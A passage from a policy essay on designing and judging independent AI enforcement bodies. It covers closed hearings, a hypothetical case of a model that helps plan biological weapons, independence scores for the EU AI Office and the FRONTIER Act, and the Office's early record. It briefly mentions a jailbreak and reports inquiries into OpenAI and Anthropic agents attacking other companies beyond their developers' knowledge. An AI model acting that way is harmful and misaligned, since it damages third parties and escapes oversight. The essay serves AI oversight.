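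Britain also uses special advocates, lawyers with clearances who argue for a party in closed hearings. Once they have read the secret evidence, they normally can't discuss it with the party they represent. A special advocate for Anthropic could have challenged the government's reasoning, but could not have asked an engineer whether the jailbreak worked on other models. The government also controls clearances, which creates another risk. In early 2025 Trump ordered officials to suspend clearances at law firms that had worked for his opponents, though judges found several of these orders unconstitutional. A court should therefore keep its own list of cleared advocates, and the government should have to persuade a judge before removing one. An order against a developer should also have to be justified by evidence that the developer's vetted lawyers can read, with secret intelligence used only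 as support.

### From a biological finding to a public notice

Suppose a country has a civilian enforcement body with these powers and a middle category of protected information. On Monday 3 May 2027, its evaluators finish the pathogen test with 80 people. The model is on sale, and users reach it through the developer's servers. The evaluators lock the prompts and plans in a secure system and send the head of the body the numbers, 22 workable plans out of 40, compared with 4 out of 40.

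By Wednesday a second team has repeated part of the test, and a biologist with a security clearance has confirmed that the plans are a serious concern. The intelligence service, which has a duty to share, tells the head and two cleared officials that an extremist group has been looking for a model to help with such work. Nobody tells the evaluators, because they don't need to know.

On Thursday 6 May the head orders the developer to block the dangerous answers or suspend the model for ten days. Six of the developer's engineers passed background checks months earlier, so they can read the prompts that afternoon and start work on a fix. If the developer had waited until the order to have them checked, the ten days might have run out before the checks were finished.

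On Friday the body publishes a short notice with the model's name, the finding that it gave serious help with biological weapons in a test, and the date the order ends. The body also alerts the AI Office and the UK institute, because other models may have the same weakness. They get the numbers and a description of the weakness, and can ask for the prompts if their governments have signed a sharing agreement.

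The developer goes to court on Monday 10 May and argues that a sample of 80 people is too small and that a written plan isn't a weapon. The court can hear both arguments in public. The model raised the success rate by 45 percentage points, with a statistical margin of roughly 27 to 63 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A better objection is that the plans might not work in a laboratory, but answering it requires a closed session. The developer's vetted lawyer and biologist attend that session and read the plans, while only a special advocate responds to the intelligence report.

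On Friday 14 May, the judge decides that the test is enough to justify the order without the intelligence report, and she extends the order for 30 days. She writes a public judgment and a longer one for people who attended the closed session. On 4 August, 90 days after the order, the body publishes the test numbers, what the developer changed, and the result of a new test.

| | Test numbers and the order | Prompts and plans | Intelligence report |
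|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head and two cleared officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's vetted engineers and lawyer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge and special advocate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleared legislative committee | Yes | On request | On request |
| Allied regulators | Yes | Under a sharing agreement | Only if the agency consents |
| Public | The order on 7 May, the numbers on 4 August | No | No |

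The case would go much worse if the developer had let people download the model's weights. An order can stop new downloads but can't recall existing copies, and anyone with a copy would learn from Friday's notice what the model can do. The body might have to delay naming the model while it warned companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully. The head should have to get the judge's approval for that delay, and renew the approval every 30 days, because a regulator that had ignored earlier warnings about the same model would have its own reasons to keep quiet.

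## Testing whether a design works

In the biological example, the head of the enforcement body stopped a dangerous model three days after the evaluators finished their test. Another official with the same powers might have waited for more evidence or for a call from a minister. Legislators can check a body's legal protections before it opens, but they have to watch its officials at work to learn how they use their powers.

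### Scoring independence on paper

The best-known measure of formal independence comes from the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi's *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002). It uses 21 questions about each regulator's legal rules, in five groups: the head, the management board, relations with government and parliament, money and organisation, and regulatory powers. Each answer has a fixed value from 0 to 1. For the head's term of office, more than eight years scores 1, five years scores 0.6 and no fixed term scores 0. Gilardi averaged the answers within each group and then averaged the five group scores. He weighted the groups equally for simplicity, admitting that any choice of weights is arbitrary.

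Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 cases in 17 countries for formal independence. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. He gave 23 cases a score of 0 because a ministry did the regulating itself. Without those cases, the average is about 0.52.

By that rule, the AI Office and the FRONTIER Act's under secretary would both get 0, because each belongs to a larger department. Scoring them question by question still helps to show which protections they lack. The FRONTIER Act scores are based on H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as introduced on 23 July 2026, not on Trahan's later revision. Neither arrangement has a board, so the table leaves out the group of questions about boards and averages the other four groups.

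| Question | AI Office | Score | FRONTIER Act | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head's term | No fixed term | 0 | No fixed term | 0 |
| Who appoints the head | The Commission collectively | 0.25 | The Commerce Secretary | 0 |
| Dismissal | No specific rule in the AI Act | 0.33 | At the Secretary's discretion | 0 |
| Other government posts | No specific rule | 0 | No specific rule | 0 |
| Reappointment | No limit | 0 | No limit | 0 |
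| Independence required for the job | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Average for the head | | 0.10 | | 0 |
| Independence stated in law | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Duties to the government | Fully accountable to the Commission | 0 | Fully accountable to the Secretary | 0 |
| Duties to the legislature | Reports for information | 0.67 | Reports for information | 0.67 |
| Who else can overturn decisions | The Commission | 0 | The Secretary | 0 |
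| Average for relations | | 0.17 | | 0.17 |
| Source of money | EU budget | 0 | Federal budget | 0 |
| Control of the budget | The Commission | 0 | The department | 0 |
| Internal organisation | The Commission | 0 | The department | 0 |
| Staffing | The Commission | 0 | The department | 0 |
| Average for money and organisation | | 0 | | 0 |
| Regulatory powers | Shared with the Commission | 0.25 | Shared with the Secretary and attorneys general | 0.25 |
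| Total | | 0.13 | | 0.10 |

Neither law has a rule on dismissing the head, but the scores differ because EU staff law protects officials from arbitrary dismissal. In the United States, whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them unless a statute provides otherwise.

Both totals are very low. Among the 33 regulators in Gilardi's first study, the lowest score for a separate agency was 0.21, for Germany's drug regulator. The difference between 0.13 and 0.10 means very little. Gilardi gives half a point to a body that gets some of its money from industry fees, so counting the bill's small registration fee would raise its total to 0.14, above the AI Office's. Senate confirmation of the head, which Trahan's revision adds, would raise it by the same amount. A ban on dismissal over policy would raise it by slightly less than the fee, though a regulator's designers should not treat a registration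 fee as worth more than removal protection.

The regulatory powers group has only one question, so a single judgement determines a quarter of the total score. The AI Office gets 0.25 on that question in the table because the Commission makes the formal decisions. Marcelin describes the office as having sole authority over general-purpose models, which would justify a 1. That would raise the office's total to 0.32, although its head would be no harder to replace.

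The score depends even more on whose influence is being tested. The table treats the Commission as the government. If the test is instead whether the Commission is independent of national governments, the same questions give it roughly 0.75, because commissioners have five-year terms and may not take instructions, and the Commission organises its own staff and has sole power over the rules for frontier models. The higher score is the relevant one for pressure from the French or German government, while the lower score applies to pressure from inside the Commission, such as from the trade commissioner.

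Gilardi's scoring also counts duties to report to parliament as a loss of independence. A body with no such duty gets a full point, so a designer aiming for the highest score would remove the reports that let legislators discover a failure. The 21 questions are more useful as a checklist than for ranking bodies.

### From legal independence to actual independence

Martino Maggetti, another political scientist, compared formal and actual independence at 16 European regulators of telecoms, finance and competition. He judged actual independence from politicians by factors such as how often they were in contact with regulators, how partisan appointments were, and how much politicians influenced the budget. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reports only a weak link between formal and actual independence. Regulators with more legal protection were slightly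 more independent in practice, but legal protection accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. With only 16 cases, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out either no effect or a large one.

Maggetti found that Sweden's financial regulator had strong legal protection but less independence in practice, while Germany's, BaFin, was more independent than its statute suggested. BaFin's later history shows how hard it is to measure independence in practice. In 2019 it banned bets against the shares of Wirecard, a payments company, and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported irregularities there. Wirecard collapsed the next year in a huge fraud. The European Securities and Markets Authority then found that BaFin's frequent and detailed reports to the finance ministry had raised the risk of political influence. BaFin may have changed after Maggetti studied it, or his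 measures may have missed the problem.

Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence*, used a larger sample of 175 agencies. The survey covered 88 countries and seven policy areas, according to the *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009*. They inferred each agency's independence from which legal protections tended to occur together, much as an exam board can infer ability from a pattern of answers, rather than weighting every question equally. The method of appointing the head and the breadth of the agency's powers were largely unrelated to the other items. Both are among the items that easily changed the totals above.

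In later work, Hanretty and Koop treated the departure of agency heads around changes of government as a sign of political influence. They found that agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. But Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, studied about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 agencies in 16 western European countries and found that the more formal independence an agency had, the more likely the government was to appoint someone with ties to a governing party. A minister who can't instruct or dismiss the head of a regulator has more reason to choose a loyal one. A legislature that gives the head of an AI body a secure term should therefore also tighten the appointment rules.

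### Whether independent regulators get better results

In 2005 Gilardi wrote that nobody knew whether independent agencies improved policy, "and we should be worried about that". Researchers have since found some benefits, mostly in fields where results are easy to count:

- Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman (2006) studied what telephone companies in 15 EU countries charged rivals to connect to their networks. Companies that the state partly owned tended to charge more, but a more independent regulator reduced this effect.
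- John Cubbin and Jon Stern (2006) studied electricity in 28 developing countries. Those with a regulatory law and a better-designed regulator had more generating capacity per person.
- Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities in developed countries. Authorities with more formal independence made better decisions, judging by specialist ratings, and duties to answer to politicians had no clear effect.

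The last result is a mildly encouraging sign that an AI body can be both independent and accountable. But all three studies are vulnerable to reverse causation. A government that already intends to leave its regulator alone gives up little by writing independence into law, so good behaviour may lead to the law rather than result from it. Governments also don't grant independence at random. In Gilardi's data, they gave more of it to regulators of telecoms and electricity, where they wanted private investment, than to regulators of food, medicines and the environment. Following the same country before and after a new law, as Cubbin and Stern did, helps somewhat, but a government that reforms its regulator often changes other things in the same year.

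The results carry over to AI safety only in part. An independent telecoms regulator reassures investors that the government won't change the rules once they have built a network. In AI, the more likely danger is that the government wants to protect the developer, and a regulator can resist that only if it is independent of both. Researchers can also track telecoms prices and the number of power stations every year, but they can't observe the catastrophes a regulator has prevented. The findings about politics probably transfer better, since ministers have similar reasons to place allies at AI and telecoms regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti also note that older agencies tend to be more independent in practice, and every AI body is new.

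### Two tools made for AI

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to compare AI regulation in China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. It assesses each one's full set of official AI policies instead of its best-known law. For enforcement bodies, the most relevant criteria concern whether the responsible institutions can carry out those policies. The scorer chooses from an ordered list of descriptions for each item, cites the provision that supports the choice, and records any missing evidence and the cutoff date.

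That discipline lets critics easily check a score. But Prabhakar and colleagues assess policies only as written and don't try to measure enforcement. Their policy information runs to 15 August 2026, when the AI Office had held its powers for 13 days and had not yet used them.

The second tool tests who is able to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every developer, funder and regulator answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for letting it run? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop the system, which somebody must have used or tested under observation. An organisation that has never stopped anything can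 say so, which the authors prefer to a description of its procedures.

Under one definition, an outside checker is independent only if the organisation it checks neither pays it nor has authority over it. Applying this to an enforcement body means establishing who can remove its members and who pays them. Developers can neither remove nor pay the AI Office's staff, but the Commission pays all of them and can move the head. A verifier hired by a developer under the July FRONTIER Act fails the definition on both counts, because the developer pays it and can remove it. The bill also sets no test of independence for the under secretary who licenses the verifiers.

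These questions take a few minutes and are hard to answer evasively, advantages that Gilardi's index lacks. But they miss subtler pressure, such as an official's hope of a job with a developer. The proposal is also untested. It includes a review of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to halts in stock trading, nearly all of which began as a single rule. That supports starting small, but it doesn't show that these questions would improve AI safety.

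### Signs of failure

Once an enforcement body is running, outsiders can watch for signs that its officials aren't doing their jobs. The time limits below are suggestions, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Sign | When to worry | Remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal information requests | None within three months of a serious public incident | Make the head explain at a hearing, and set deadlines for deciding whether to investigate | Legislature |
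| Long vacancies | A senior or key technical post is empty for more than six months | Publish how long each post has been empty, and simplify hiring | Auditor, then legislature |
| Undisclosed meetings | The public learns of a meeting from a leak | Inspect the records and order their release | Ombudsman, then court |
| Unexplained settlements | A case ends without published terms and reasons | Require a judge's approval | Court, if the legislature gives it the power |
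| Reports withdrawn or delayed | A report disappears, or is 30 days late without a reason | Find out who stopped it, and send future reports to legislators directly | Auditor and legislature |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, such as a report being late because somebody found an error in it. But when several signs appear together, as CAISSI's leadership turnover and halted assessments did, legislators should assume that something is wrong until the body shows otherwise.

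Rules for settlements need to be set in advance, because both sides are content with the deal and nobody has a reason to sue. In 1971 President Nixon told the Justice Department not to pursue an appeal in a competition case against ITT, a conglomerate, and the department later settled with the company. Congress responded in 1974 by requiring the department to publish and explain its proposed settlements in civil competition cases, and a judge must now find that each one is in the public interest. An AI statute could require the same for any settlement about a serious safety breach. Courts have seldom rejected these settlements, so the main benefit is probably that officials have to write down their reasons.

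An ombudsman investigates complaints about poor administration, usually without the power to give orders. In 2022 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's handling of a request for text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, a vaccine maker. The Commission didn't have to accept her finding, and a court annulled its refusal to release the messages only after The New York Times sued, in 2025. Complaining to an ombudsman about an AI regulator is free and a good first step, but someone also has to be willing to sue.

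Auditors can look inside a body without waiting for a complaint. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report each year on the market for verifiers and on verifiers' independence from the industry. Those reports should also cover the under secretary, whose failures would affect every verifier. The bill would also require a report to Congress every six months on the use of emergency orders. That report should include warnings that led to no order, because otherwise a Secretary who ignored every warning would have nothing to report.

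Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate, by 2 August 2028, whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and to report to the European Parliament. Because the Commission will be evaluating its own office, Parliament should ask the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, for a separate review.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after those powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but the office easily avoids the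 first sign of failure on either date.

A legislator who tracked only the number of information requests would think the office had done more on safety than it had. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests and that the Commission would not name them. As Mondaq explains, those 30 or so had failed to publish summaries of their training data, and the office asked them about copyright. A separate set of requests asked developers about safety, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The recipients of that set included developers of some of the most advanced models, but there is no public count.

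In September the Commission was also building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. Lawyers disputed how far the AI Act applied. "Investigating" may have been too strong, because in November the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, still said that formal investigations could follow.

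On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible, and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

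That admission is the most worrying part of the record so far, because the office can't set sensible priorities if newspapers hear of incidents before it does. The developers may have broken their duty to report without undue delay, or they may have learned of the incidents late themselves. The Commission could reduce late reporting by issuing guidance on how many hours "undue delay" allows. If the developers learned late, they need better internal monitoring, which the office can examine under the act's safety duties.

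The office has improved on vacancies. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to a post that had long been empty. Its contacts with developers are harder to judge, because the Commission told reporters that it was in "close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents but gave no details. Commission managers must publish their meetings with lobbyists, but meetings about an open case might not count as lobbying. The office should at least keep a dated log of these contacts that auditors can read. No settlement with a frontier developer is public, and no required report is known to be missing.

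Some outside scrutiny has begun. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office described its enforcement work on 16 November to the Advisory Forum, a group of companies, researchers and civil society organisations that advises on the act. The forum can ask the office difficult questions, although it has no power to demand documents. The members elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera, who had publicly criticised the Commission's possible priorities, as one of two co-chairs.

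The AI Office's workload is also growing. On 2 December an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect. National authorities and the office share enforcement, and the public can complain to the office about systems in its remit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These complaints are likely to be numerous and urgent, and could draw staff away from frontier safety.

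By early December, the public record showed no fine, binding order or completed model evaluation under the office's new powers. Four months is too short to call this a failure, since competition cases often take years. But California's attorney general, who lacks the Commission's powers to test models or order their withdrawal, had already sued OpenAI. The European Parliament could ask the office to say by August 2027 whether it has opened a case over the 2026 incidents and, if not, why. Parliament could also ask how many models the office has tested itself and how many incidents the office first learned of from the press.
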